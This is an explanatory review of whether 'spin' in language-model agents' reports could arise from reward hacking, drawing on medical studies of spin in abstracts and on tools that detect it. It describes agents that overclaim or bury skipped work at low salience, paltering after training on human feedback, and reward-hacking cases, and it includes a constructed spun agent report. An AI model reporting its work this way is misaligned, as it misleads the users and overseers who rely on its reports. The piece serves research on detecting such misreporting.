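# Front-loaded spin as a route to reward hacking in language models

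## What spin and reward hacking are, and how they might connect

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are. The term comes from politics and public relations, but medical researchers have used it for well over a decade to describe a fault they can measure in published papers, especially in abstracts. Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system raises its training score in a way that does not achieve what its developers wanted the score to measure. The two may be connected in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models partly on scores for their written answers, and the grader often sees a report of the work but little of the work itself. If flattering reports score higher than plain ones, training could push models towards writing them.

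### One set of results, written up twice

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to speed up a web page. The page takes 4.0 seconds to load and the company wants 2.0. It also sets two minor targets: memory use down by at least 10%, and no more than 5 errors per thousand visits, where there are now 9. When the agent stops, the page loads in 3.8 seconds, memory use is down by 18% and errors are down to 4 per thousand. A plain report might run:

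> The page still takes 3.8 seconds to load, against a target of 2.0, so the work has missed its main goal. It took 4.0 seconds before the changes. Memory use fell by 18% (target: 10%) and errors fell from 9 to 4 per thousand visits (target: 5 or fewer).

The same results with spin:

> The page now uses 18% less memory and produces less than half as many errors, beating both targets. It also loads faster. The changes are ready for review. Notes: loading time is 3.8 seconds; the target was 2.0.

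Every sentence in both versions is true, and both include the most important figure. But a reader who stops after two sentences of the spun version will think the job succeeded. Even a reader who reaches the note cannot tell that "faster" means a 5% improvement, because the spun version omits the old loading time.

### Definitions of spin

Most later work builds on the definition of spin that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues gave in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010). They appraised 72 trials in which the primary outcome, the result a trial sets out in advance to measure, showed no statistically significant difference between treatments. They defined spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" that emphasize a benefit of the new treatment despite that result, or that distract the reader from it.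 They found spin in the conclusions of more than half the abstracts.

The definition fits the web page example, where loading time is the primary outcome and the spun report draws attention to memory and errors instead. It is harder to apply to a request such as "review these files", where nobody has fixed a main result beforehand and a rater has to decide what it was. *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) defines spin more broadly, as reporting that does not faithfully reflect the nature and range of the findings and that could affect readers' impression of them. This definition does not require a main result, but it leaves more to the rater's judgement.

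Other researchers have defined spin differently. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on spin. Twenty defined it as reporting practices that distort interpretation in a favourable direction, and nine as a mismatch between the results and a more favourable interpretation. In the other six, researchers looked for unwarranted causal language or conclusions that went beyond the data. The choice of definition matters for language models because a rater who looks only for mismatches could pass the spun web-page report, in which every claim agrees with the results.

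The definition of spin leaves out motive, so a rater can work from the text and the results alone. This helps because motive is hard to establish. Boutron and Ravaud list several possible sources of spin, including poor understanding of method, copying common practice, unconscious habit and a wish to mislead, and they think it is almost impossible to tell which one lies behind a given paper.

### False claims, omissions and buried weaknesses

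If the spun report said "It meets all three targets" instead of "It also loads faster than before", it would contain a false claim. Such a claim is an overclaim when it contradicts the record of the work, meaning the log of the agent's actions, outputs and test results. If the report left out the closing note, it would omit a material weakness. With the note included, the report buries the weakness by disclosing it late and briefly, where few readers will weigh it. Front-loading, which usually accompanies burying, means placing favourable material where people read first, in a title, an abstract or the opening lines, or in the closing chat message that stands in for an agent's long record.

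False claims, omissions and buried weaknesses each need a different check. An evaluator can catch a false claim by comparing it with the record, but catching an omission requires deciding what the report should have contained. A buried weakness passes both checks, so the evaluator has to examine its position and prominence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sort misleading output into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", their term for technically true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed test for fabrication, the easiest of the three to check, and nine test for omission. Three touch on distortion, but none makes it the main subject.

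Even a careful test of honesty can miss a buried admission. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of file-review tasks, OverclaimBench, to test whether agents misstate the scope of their work. The paper labels each run in which an agent did not open every file as an overclaim, an omission or an admission. A judge model reads the agent's final reply and any saved report that the reply does not reproduce. The label depends on whether the agent disclosed the gap, not on where it did so. That suits the paper's question, but an admission near the end of a long saved file can count the same as one in the first line of the reply.

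A weakness buried in a report can also be missing altogether for someone who reads only part of it. Chiu and colleagues distinguish results left out of the abstract but given in the body from results never reported at all. A clinician who relies on the abstract, as many do, misses both. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) gives this reliance as the reason abstracts are especially prone to spin. Users of coding agents are in a similar position if they read the closing message but not the log. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes agents that do mention skipped work, but "in a low-salience way". A limitations section may list the item without making clear that the agent left out part of the task. Greenblatt draws on personal use, mostly of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on tasks harder to check than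 most.

### Why an early summary proves nothing

Putting the conclusion first is ordinary good writing. Abstracts, briefings and news stories open with the main result because many readers stop there, and those who continue need to know what the details are for. The plain web-page report also leads with its main result, which is bad news. Every summary also leaves something out, and Boutron and Ravaud point out that a single concluding sentence will inevitably lose some nuance of the methods and data. An evaluator who counted every upbeat opening as spin would wrongly flag many honest reports of work that went well.

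An opening should be judged by whether it accurately represents the results behind it. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* shows how raters can apply this test. Its categories of spin include focusing on significant secondary results and overemphasising benefits while acknowledging that the primary outcome was not significant, so an acknowledgement does not by itself clear a paper. The classification has a separate category for papers that state the failed primary outcome clearly and do not try to overshadow it. The two minor targets that the web-page agent met are worth reporting, and it could describe them as warmly as it liked once the reader knew about the loading time.

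Anthropic draws a similar line in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. Claude may not create false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis" and similar methods, but it may choose what to emphasise. For example, if a grieving pet owner asks whether they could have prevented the death, Claude should not necessarily tell them that nothing could have been done, but it may emphasise how much clearer things look in hindsight.

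Detecting spin in the order of facts requires a baseline. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave models the same favourable and adverse facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once with an institutional aim such as raising enrolment. The models rarely dropped facts, but they tended to put favourable ones earlier when given the aim. A model that opened with the benefits in both conditions would have shown no shift. Because an instruction caused the shift, the result shows that models can slant an account through the order of its facts, but not whether training makes them do so unasked.

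### Training against a score

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model (an automated grader), or a program, such as a set of tests that code must pass.

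Human judgement is expensive, so developers often train a reward model to stand in for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such pairs the reward model learns to give every answer a single number, r, in such a way that the difference between two numbers predicts the choice:

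P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance that people prefer A. The developers then train the language model to raise the average value of

r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and the constant β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The number r contains no information about why people preferred an answer. If they liked the spun web-page report because it seemed to describe a more successful job, the reward model can learn to score that style of report higher. Wang and colleagues name formatting and an authoritative tone as surface features that win approval this way and are then exploited in training.

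Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the general pattern of reward hacking through proxies, which are measures that stand in for what people care about. User ratings stand in for helpfulness, for example, and passing tests stands in for working code. In one early case, a simulated boat went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished its race. In another, closer to spin, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball it was supposed to grab, and the human observer mistook this for a grasp.

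In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, this can hold only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that behaviour doesn't affect it. Using a score as a proxy for an aim therefore almost always leaves some room for hacking. Whether training leads to spin in particular is an empirical question.

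### Four links, each of which can fail

The hypothesis that spin is a form of reward hacking in language models needs four things to be true.

1. Graders give spun reports higher scores than plain reports of the same results.
2. Training passes that preference on to the model.
3. The trained model moves good news forward and bad news back more than it did before.
4. Readers of its reports end up with a worse picture of the results.

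Graders might not favour spin at all. One who reads to the end, or checks the report against the record, could mark the spun version down. Peer review offers an imperfect human parallel. Boutron and Ravaud describe a randomised trial in which reviewers received one of two versions of a paper, identical except that the main finding was positive in one and negative in the other. Reviewers recommended the positive version more often and gave the negative version's methods lower marks, although the methods sections were identical. But the trial changed the finding, whereas a test of spin has to keep the findings fixed and change only the wording. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and Kouzy, 2025) tested 22 language models and found that they were more swayed by spin than human experts when interpreting medical abstracts, though they could generally recognise it.

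A case at OpenAI suggests that a scoring preference can survive training without being large or deliberate, although a weak or inconsistent one might still lose out to everything else the score reflects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended habit of its models, using metaphors about goblins and gremlins, to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. Developers applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. A preference for good news in the first line could spread the same way, though a style of reporting is harder to count than particular words.

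Putting good news first is only one way to favour it. A model under pressure to please can also use warmer adjectives, leave out the weakness or declare success. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that paltering, which is misleading by selective truths, became the most harmful of four misleading habits after training on human feedback. Paltering is similar to burying a weakness, but the finding doesn't measure the order in which points appear. The words "than it did before" also matter, because models learn from human writing, which already contains spin. By one count that Boutron and Ravaud cite, positive words in medical abstracts became almost nine times as common between the late 1970s and 2014. If a model spun just as much before its outputs were graded, it would be imitating its sources rather than reward hacking.

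Front-loaded spin may also not affect readers, who may read to the end or learn to discount a cheerful opening. The score would then have risen because of a quirk of style that did little harm to anyone. This would not be reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the true reward would not have fallen.

None of the links assumes that a model intends to deceive. Shi and colleagues count any output that systematically produces false beliefs as deception, so successful spin qualifies whatever its cause. They call deception "strategic" only when there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason. Greenblatt thinks the main cause of overselling is poor incentives in the grading of hard-to-check tasks, and he suspects a jumble of learned heuristics more than deliberate sabotage.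 The spun web-page report would read the same whether or not the deception was strategic, but the remedies would differ. Shi and colleagues expect misleading habits that are side effects of training to respond to a changed training signal, whereas strategic deception would call for limits on the system's objectives and on what it knows about its own situation.

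## Rating spin by hand, and how often it is found in abstracts

Testing whether training makes language models spin requires a way to decide whether a text contains spin. Medical researchers have had one since 2010, when Boutron and colleagues set out a rating procedure in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. Chiu and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of published papers. Nine of these used or adapted Boutron's procedure, including all eight that graded the severity of spin in trials' conclusions.

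### How a rater works through a paper

Boutron and colleagues drew their 72 trials with nonsignificant primary results from 616 reports published in December 2006. By convention, a result is nonsignificant when its p-value is 0.05 or more, meaning that if the two treatments were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 5% or more of such trials. Spin is easier to rate in these trials because a favourable message cannot rest on the main result. Spin is also most likely in these trials. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to 93 heart trials with nonsignificant results because authors' prior belief in a treatment is more likely to colour their reading of such results.

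The rater works in four steps.

1. Identify the primary outcome. Authors usually name it in the introduction or methods. Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013), in *“Spin” in wound care research*, also accepted the outcome that authors had used to calculate how many patients they needed.
2. Read the title, the results and conclusions of the abstract, and the results, discussion and conclusions of the main text, and compare the emphasis of each with the primary result.
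3. Name the strategy behind any mismatch, using a fixed list.
4. Grade the severity of the spin in the abstract's conclusions and in the main text's.

Most strategies on the list replace the primary comparison with a more flattering one. Authors may dwell on a secondary outcome that improved, as the spun web-page report does with memory and errors. They may pick out a subgroup, such as older patients, in whom the treatment seemed to work, although examining enough subgroups will usually turn one up by chance. Or they may report a within-group change, that treated patients got better during the trial, even though the trial was meant to compare two groups and the other group may have got better too.

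Another form of spin is to claim that two treatments work equally well because a trial found no significant difference between them. A small trial can easily miss a real difference. Such a claim needs a noninferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment may be and then test whether it stays within that margin. *Spin in dental publications*, a review of studies of spin in dentistry, lists claims of equivalence as the most common spin in the conclusions of trial abstracts.

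Raters grade the severity of spin by checking whether the conclusion acknowledges the nonsignificant primary result, expresses uncertainty, and recommends further trials. Spin is high if the conclusion does none of these, and moderate if it leaves out the primary result but expresses uncertainty or recommends further trials. In Khan and colleagues' version of the scale, acknowledging the result is enough for a low grade. Lockyer and colleagues also require uncertainty and a call for further trials, so two teams could grade the same conclusion differently.

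On Khan and colleagues' wording, the spin in the web-page report would be rated low because the closing note gives the loading time and the target. Without the note, it would be rated high. The rating depends on whether a report acknowledges a weakness, regardless of how late or how briefly it does so. Spin that leaves the weakness to a brief note at the end is therefore rated as the mildest kind, and an evaluator interested in placement would have to record position separately.

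### Why two people rate each paper

Whether a paragraph "focuses" on a secondary outcome is a matter of judgement. Most teams therefore have two people rate every paper independently and settle disagreements by discussion, with a third person to decide if necessary. This stops one rater's habits from determining the count. It also lets the team measure how far the ratings depend on who makes them, usually with a statistic called kappa:

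κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Khan and colleagues report values from 0.64, for the results sections of abstracts, to 0.79, for the results sections of main texts. If each rater flagged 41% of the abstracts' results sections, the share the team finally judged to contain spin, they would agree by chance 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.64 would then mean that they agreed on about 83% of papers and disagreed on about one in six. Agreement in the wound-care ratings was similar, with kappas from 0.62 to 0.76.

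Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. They work from the same form, often after practising on it together, and they usually know who wrote the paper and who paid for it. Only two of the 34 studies in Chiu and colleagues' review hid the authors, funder or journal from the raters. The list of strategies also has an open category for anything else the raters consider spin, which leaves much to their judgment.

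Raters cannot apply the full procedure to a paper that does not specify a primary outcome, and such papers are common. Lockyer and colleagues found 132 trials of treatments for leg, foot and pressure ulcers, and 43 of them did not specify one. For those 43, the team could only count favourable claims and compare the results in the abstract with those in the main text.

### How common spin is

Across studies of clinical trials of all kinds, Chiu and colleagues found that the median rate of spin was 56.8% in abstracts and 56.5% in main texts. The rates ranged from 9.7% to 83.6% for abstracts and from 18.8% to 100% for main texts. The 100% came from a study of only ten trials of implanted heart defibrillators, whose raters counted faults such as failing to compare risks with benefits. The two medians come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so their closeness doesn't show that spin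 is equally common in the abstracts and main texts of the same papers. Among randomised trials that had tried and failed to show that one treatment was better, the medians were 60.5% for abstracts and 60.3% for main texts, each based on five measurements.

Counts from 2025 and 2026 are just as scattered:

- Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology Randomized Controlled Trials*, found spin in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%).
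- Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, found it in 26% of abstracts from 119 trials in leading journals.
- Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Among the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary result, the figure was 14.
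- *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) puts the rate at 88% of 147 small preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement.
- *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) gives its rate in the title.

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. The physiotherapy raters scored an abstract as spun if it failed to mention adverse events, as 144 of 160 did. In the hip and knee study, the most common fault was stressing a treatment's benefits in a trial meant only to find out whether a larger one was feasible. In *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021) found actual spin in 75% of 87 trials, and actual or "potential" spin, such as a failure to discuss the study's limitations, in 95% of the same trials. A spin rate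 for a language model would mean little without the checklist used to measure it and a rate for human writers on the same checklist.

### Where in a paper spin gathers

Two studies that give spin rates by section do not consistently show higher rates in titles and abstracts than in main texts. We would expect higher rates there if spin were mainly a matter of putting good news first.

| Section | Boutron and colleagues (72 trials) | Khan and colleagues (93 trials) |
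|---|---|---|
| Title | 18% | 11% |
| Abstract: results | 38% | 41% |
| Abstract: conclusions | 58% | 48% |
| Main text: results | 29% | 38% |
| Main text: discussion | 43% | 38% |
| Main text: conclusions | 50% | 54% |

Conclusions contain the most spin and titles the least, though many titles only name the treatment and the disease, which leaves little room for spin. The abstract's conclusions have more spin than the main text's in the older sample and less in the heart trials, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The overall rates also differ in direction. According to Lockyer and colleagues, Boutron and colleagues found spin somewhere in 68% of abstracts and 61% of main texts. Khan and colleagues found it in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts. Raters are slightly more likely to find spin in a main text because they check three of its sections and only two of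 the abstract's.

Other studies found more spin in the main text than in the abstract. In *Some superiority trials with nonsignificant results published in high impact factor journals*, Rajendrabose, Collet and colleagues (2024) rated 147 trials from 2021 and found spin in the main-text conclusions of 35 and the abstract conclusions of 25. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* also reports more spin in main texts, although its text and tables give different percentages.

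High spin seems more common in abstracts than in main texts, but the evidence is thin. Chiu and colleagues combined the studies that had graded trials with nonsignificant results and found high spin in 30% of abstract conclusions and 22% of main-text conclusions. The first figure covers 474 abstracts and the second only 346 main texts, so differences between the papers may explain part of the gap. Lockyer and colleagues compared the two sections within one group of trials and found high spin in 22% of abstract conclusions and 11% of main-text conclusions, but these were only six and three papers. They noticed that authors were more willing to admit the nonsignificant result, or to call for more research, in the main text. In the heart trials, high spin was rare and slightly more common in main texts (eight cases) than in abstracts (five). About three-quarters of the spun conclusions in each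 section had only low spin.

Muller and colleagues offer the most useful comparison for anyone studying summaries, because they rated three versions of the same 119 trials: the full text, the abstract, and an infographic, which is a one-page visual summary. Many health professionals read the infographic instead of the paper. In the results sections, spin became more common as the format became shorter:

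| | Full text | Abstract | Infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin in results | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Spin in conclusions | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| Any spin | 26% | 26% | 33% |

The results sections of infographics had clearly more spin than those of abstracts or full texts, but the difference between abstracts and full texts could be due to chance. The conclusions showed no such increase, and 37 infographics had no conclusions. Press releases are another short format that many people read instead of the paper. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* reports a modest difference, with spin in 33 of 70 releases and in 28 of the corresponding papers' abstract conclusions.

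Within the abstract, then, spin is most common at the end. This is weak evidence about front-loading, because most medical journals require a fixed order for abstracts, with the conclusions last. Chat messages have no set order, so we can't infer from the medical figures where a person or a model would put the good news in one.

### What the abstract leaves out

Abstracts differ from main texts more clearly in what they leave out. Among the 43 wound-care trials with no stated primary outcome, Lockyer and colleagues found at least one nonsignificant result in 74% of main texts but only 28% of abstracts. The typical paper in this group reported nine outcomes in its main text and three in its abstract. Significant results dropped out much less often, appearing in 72% of main texts and 51% of abstracts.

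The imbalance is clearest in the 26 papers whose main texts contained both significant and nonsignificant results. Ten of their abstracts gave only significant results, two gave only nonsignificant ones, six gave both, and eight did not mention significance. The numbers are small, but a split of ten to two would be unlikely if results had been cut at random. Nobody had declared beforehand which result mattered most in these trials, so the authors could choose which to feature.

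Abstracts also often omit the size of effects. Velde and colleagues found no estimate of the effect's size in 60 of 87 abstracts, compared with ten of the full texts. In 11 of the papers, the abstract drew a stronger conclusion than the full text.

The physiotherapy study found that 78 of 160 abstracts omitted a primary outcome. That count does not separate good results from bad ones, so it does not show why they were omitted. Singstock and colleagues describe a trial where the motive for emphasizing one number over another is easier to guess. The researchers had redesigned the trial midway, so nobody could properly assess its primary outcome. Its abstract emphasized a response rate of 51.7% and called the treatment "encouraging", although patients' disease was controlled for only 4.4 months.

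For the hypothesis about language models, these studies suggest checking the front of a report for omissions as well as exaggeration. Human authors tend to leave unfavourable results out of the abstract, though they do not reliably exaggerate more there than elsewhere. An evaluator could therefore list the favourable and unfavourable results in an agent's full report and compare how many of each appear in its closing message.

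### Why human authors spin

Industry funding is an obvious possible cause of spin, but the evidence is inconclusive. Chiu and colleagues combined seven studies covering 1,110 papers and found spin 8% more common in industry-funded work, with a margin of error from 13% less common to 34% more common. In the wound-care trials, eight of nine industry-funded abstracts had spin in their conclusions, compared with six of ten with nonprofit funding, but Lockyer and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test. Khan and colleagues found no significant association with funding or with authors' declared conflicts of interest.

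The myeloma trials show the reverse pattern. Singstock and colleagues found spin in 14 of the 54 trials with full or partial industry funding and in 8 of the 12 with only nonprofit funding. One likely reason is that industry trials succeeded more often, and authors with a good main result have less need of spin. Of the 37 trials funded by industry alone, 30 met their primary outcome, compared with 5 of the 12 nonprofit trials. After adjusting for this and other differences, the team found no significant effect of funding.

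*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a review in which industry-funded studies were 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. This is compatible with the findings on spin, because a favourable conclusion is spin only if the results do not support it. Companies may get favourable results by choosing trials they expect to succeed or by designing them to succeed.

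A disappointing main result predicts spin better than funding does. It was the only factor that Chiu and colleagues found to be linked with spin across several studies, and in the myeloma trials the odds of spin were about 85% lower when the primary result was significant. Part of this link follows from how spin is defined, since one form of it is distracting readers from a failed primary outcome, which can't happen when the primary outcome succeeded. Still, the link is consistent with authors using spin when an honest summary would disappoint.

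Khan and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes of spin, but they point out that prominent journals are more likely to publish positive findings, and that publishing there brings promotions and grants. Some spin is deliberate. Chiu and colleagues quote an internal drug-company email, with "spinning" in its subject line, about how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs". Other cases may start with a mistake in planning the trial. Rajendrabose and colleagues identified 19 trials of treatments that were cheaper, safer or easier to use than the standard one, where a noninferiority design might have suited better. Of these, 11 had spin in their main-text conclusions, compared with 24 of the other 128. Only three of the 14 authors who answered a survey had considered a noninferiority design. Many of these authors may have had good reasons to recommend their treatment,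 but their trial wasn't designed in a way that could support them.

If journals reward spin, human authors would be responding to a grader much as models do under the hypothesis. *Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature*, a plan for a study of the question, proposes that spin makes papers more attractive to publish and to cite. So far the evidence on citations does not support this. Khan and colleagues found that heart trials with more spin received slightly fewer citations per year, and Velde and colleagues found no link between spin and either citations or journal standing. But both teams studied only published papers, so they could not test whether spin helps a manuscript get accepted. That would require comparing accepted manuscripts with rejected ones.

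Reviewers who look for spin can reduce it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, asks its reviewers to check that authors interpret their results fairly in final reports. According to *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, reviewers or editors found spin in 55 of 64 submitted reports, and the authors addressed the comments on 47 of those 55.

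## Detecting spin automatically

Rating spin with two careful readers per report is slow, and an evaluator comparing a language model before and after training may have thousands of reports to rate. Researchers have tried to automate the work either by splitting the rater's procedure into small steps, with a separate program for each, or by giving a language model the text and asking for a verdict.

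### Splitting the job into steps

*DeSpin* (Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues, 2020) was the first tool for detecting spin. It checks the abstracts of randomised trials for three kinds of spin: replacing the primary outcome with a more favourable one, claiming that two treatments are equivalent because no difference was found, and focusing on within-group changes.

1. Find the results and conclusions sections of the abstract.
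2. Extract the primary outcome from the article, and from the public registry where researchers record their plans.
3. Extract the outcomes that the abstract reports.
4. Compare the two lists for meaning, and warn the user if the primary outcome has no match.
5. If there is a match, check its prominence. The tool warns the user if the primary outcome does not come first, or if it sits in a clause that begins with a word such as "although".

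The last step checks where the conclusion places the main outcome. Koroleva and colleagues give the example of a cancer trial designed to measure survival. Its conclusion does report that survival did not improve, but only in an "although" clause, after saying that surgeons removed more tumours completely.

The other two kinds of spin need only simple rules. The tool flags a claim that two treatments are similar unless the text mentions a noninferiority or equivalence design. It also flags any result that describes change within one group without comparing it with the other.

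Errors at each step add up. The tool found 90% of primary outcomes and 78% of reported outcomes, and recognised 91% of true matches. If these errors were independent, all three steps would succeed only about 64% of the time. The rule for within-group changes found about 115 of the 127 such statements in 180 abstracts, but also raised about 100 false alarms. Restricting it to the results and conclusions cut the false alarms to about 45. Koroleva and colleagues therefore offer the output as "potential spin" for a person to check. They report no score for the prominence rule, the part of the tool closest to front-loading.

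### Matching outcomes with language models

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, uses general-purpose language models for one of these steps. It sorts spin into misleading reporting, inappropriate interpretation and unjustified extrapolation, for example to a different group of patients. The experiment covers one task within misleading reporting, deciding whether a reported outcome is the primary outcome under another name. It assumes that both outcomes have already been extracted by other means.

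The data are pairs of outcomes that Koroleva's team had collected and labelled. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,796 pairs, of which 22% matched. Judging some pairs requires medical knowledge. "Log HbA1c" matches "glycaemic control" because HbA1c is a measure of blood sugar, but "blood pressure" does not match "systolic BP", which is only one part of it. The researchers used 300 pairs to develop their method and the other 2,496 for the final test.

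They tested four open models, OLMo, Mistral, BioMistral and Llama 3, none with more than 8 billion parameters because their graphics card could hold no more. They did the work in 2024–25, and these models were small even then. Each prompt asked whether the two outcomes matched, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no". For each model they then chose the cut-off that maximised

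J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity here is the share of true matches that the model accepts, and specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects. The best cut-offs lay between 0.1 and 0.3, so a pair could count as a match even when the model gave "no" a higher probability than "yes".

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that truly match) with sensitivity. A perfect score is 1.

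| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Comparing word stems | 0.65 |
| Best simple baseline, a sentence-comparison model | 0.67 |
| Best single language model (OLMo) | 0.75 |
| Majority vote of three language models | 0.78 |
| Older BERT models trained on labelled pairs | 0.87–0.90 |

The BERT scores come from earlier work by Koroleva's team on data that still contained duplicates, which make the task easier. The vote was right on 90% of pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right on 79%.

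The vote missed about 111 of the 534 true matches in the test set and accepted 135 pairs that did not match. A missed match will make a spin detector wrongly report that authors dropped their primary outcome, and a false match will make it overlook a real switch.

The researchers read OLMo's errors and found that they often came from unfamiliar medical terms and abbreviations, long sentences, and a tendency to accept partial reporting, such as when a trial sets out to measure pain severity and knee movement but reports only pain. Telling the models to reject partial matches helped OLMo and Mistral, but Llama applied the instruction so strictly that it found only a third of the true matches. The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers and judged more than half of the explanations valuable, though about one in ten contained invented material. Each model wrote its explanation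 after giving its verdict, so even a sensible explanation may not describe how the model reached that verdict.

Stronger models do much better when the outcomes are already in a neat list. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) used three OpenAI models to compare the outcomes registered before 150 trials with those posted afterwards. The system correctly matched 821 of 829 pairs and found 195 of 203 missing outcomes. It also caught every change of priority, such as a primary outcome demoted to secondary. The human raters saw one model's answers as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The system also can't determine whether a change was justified, so a person would still have to decide whether it amounted to spin.

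### Asking for a verdict

Outcome matching covers only a few kinds of spin, but a language model that reads the whole abstract can in principle check for every kind at once. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types, and had it rate 663 abstracts from three psychiatry journals. The model found possible or probable spin in 44.6% of them.

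Perlis first tested the method on 60 abstracts of cancer trials that had failed on their primary outcomes. Thirty contained spin, and the other 30 were the same abstracts after researchers had removed it. The model rated each abstract four times. It caught every spun version and correctly rated the rewritten ones as free of spin 91% of the time. Yun and colleagues gave the same 60 abstracts to 22 models. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. Models specialised in medicine did no better than general open ones.

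The 60 abstracts are probably easier to rate than ordinary ones, many of which fall somewhere between clear spin and none. In the example Yun and colleagues print, the spun conclusion calls the treatment "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the rewritten one says it was not more effective. A detector could score well by looking for that second statement.

### False alarms when spin is rare

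Even a detector as accurate as Perlis's would be hard to use where spin is uncommon. For example, it might rate 1,000 reports and catch all the spin, but wrongly flag 9% of the honest ones.

| Reports with spin | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 45 | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | 81 | 55% |
| 20 | 20 | 88 | 19% |

The detector is equally good in each row, but its precision falls because there are more honest reports to flag by mistake and fewer spun ones to find.

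False alarms also inflate estimates of how common spin is, as Perlis warned. If the error rates from the 60 test abstracts held for the psychiatry journals, the true rate would be about 39% instead of 44.6%. The distortion is much larger when spin is rarer. If training doubled the share of a model's reports that contained spin, from 2% to 4%, the share flagged would rise only from 10.8% to 12.6%. An evaluator could correct for this if the false-alarm rate stayed constant, but training may also change a model's style in harmless ways that set off the detector more or less often. People would therefore need to check a sample of reports from before and after training, including some that the detector did not flag.

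### Comparing part of a text with the whole

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, looked for spin indirectly by asking language models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. The models first received only the conclusions of the abstract, then the methods as well, then the results, and finally the title and full abstract. If a model answers yes from the conclusions alone but no from the full abstract, the conclusions have probably misrepresented the results. The method needs the correct answer for each trial but no labelled examples of spin. Two human annotators agreed on the correct answer for 97% of the trials.

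The best of the three models, OpenAI's o1, had an F1 score of 0.93 from the conclusions alone and 0.97 from the title and full abstract. Given the full abstract, it changed its classification from success to failure for 10 of the 104 failed trials. Six of those trials' conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them. The remaining two were false alarms, because the conclusions were clear about which treatment had done better but the model misidentified it as the new one.

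The eight genuine cases are 8% of the failed trials. Boutron et al. and Khan et al. rated failed trials by hand and found spin in about half of the abstract conclusions. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method catches only conclusions that hide the failure completely. If a conclusion praises three secondary outcomes and then admits that the primary one failed, the model will answer "failed" both times and the method will flag nothing.

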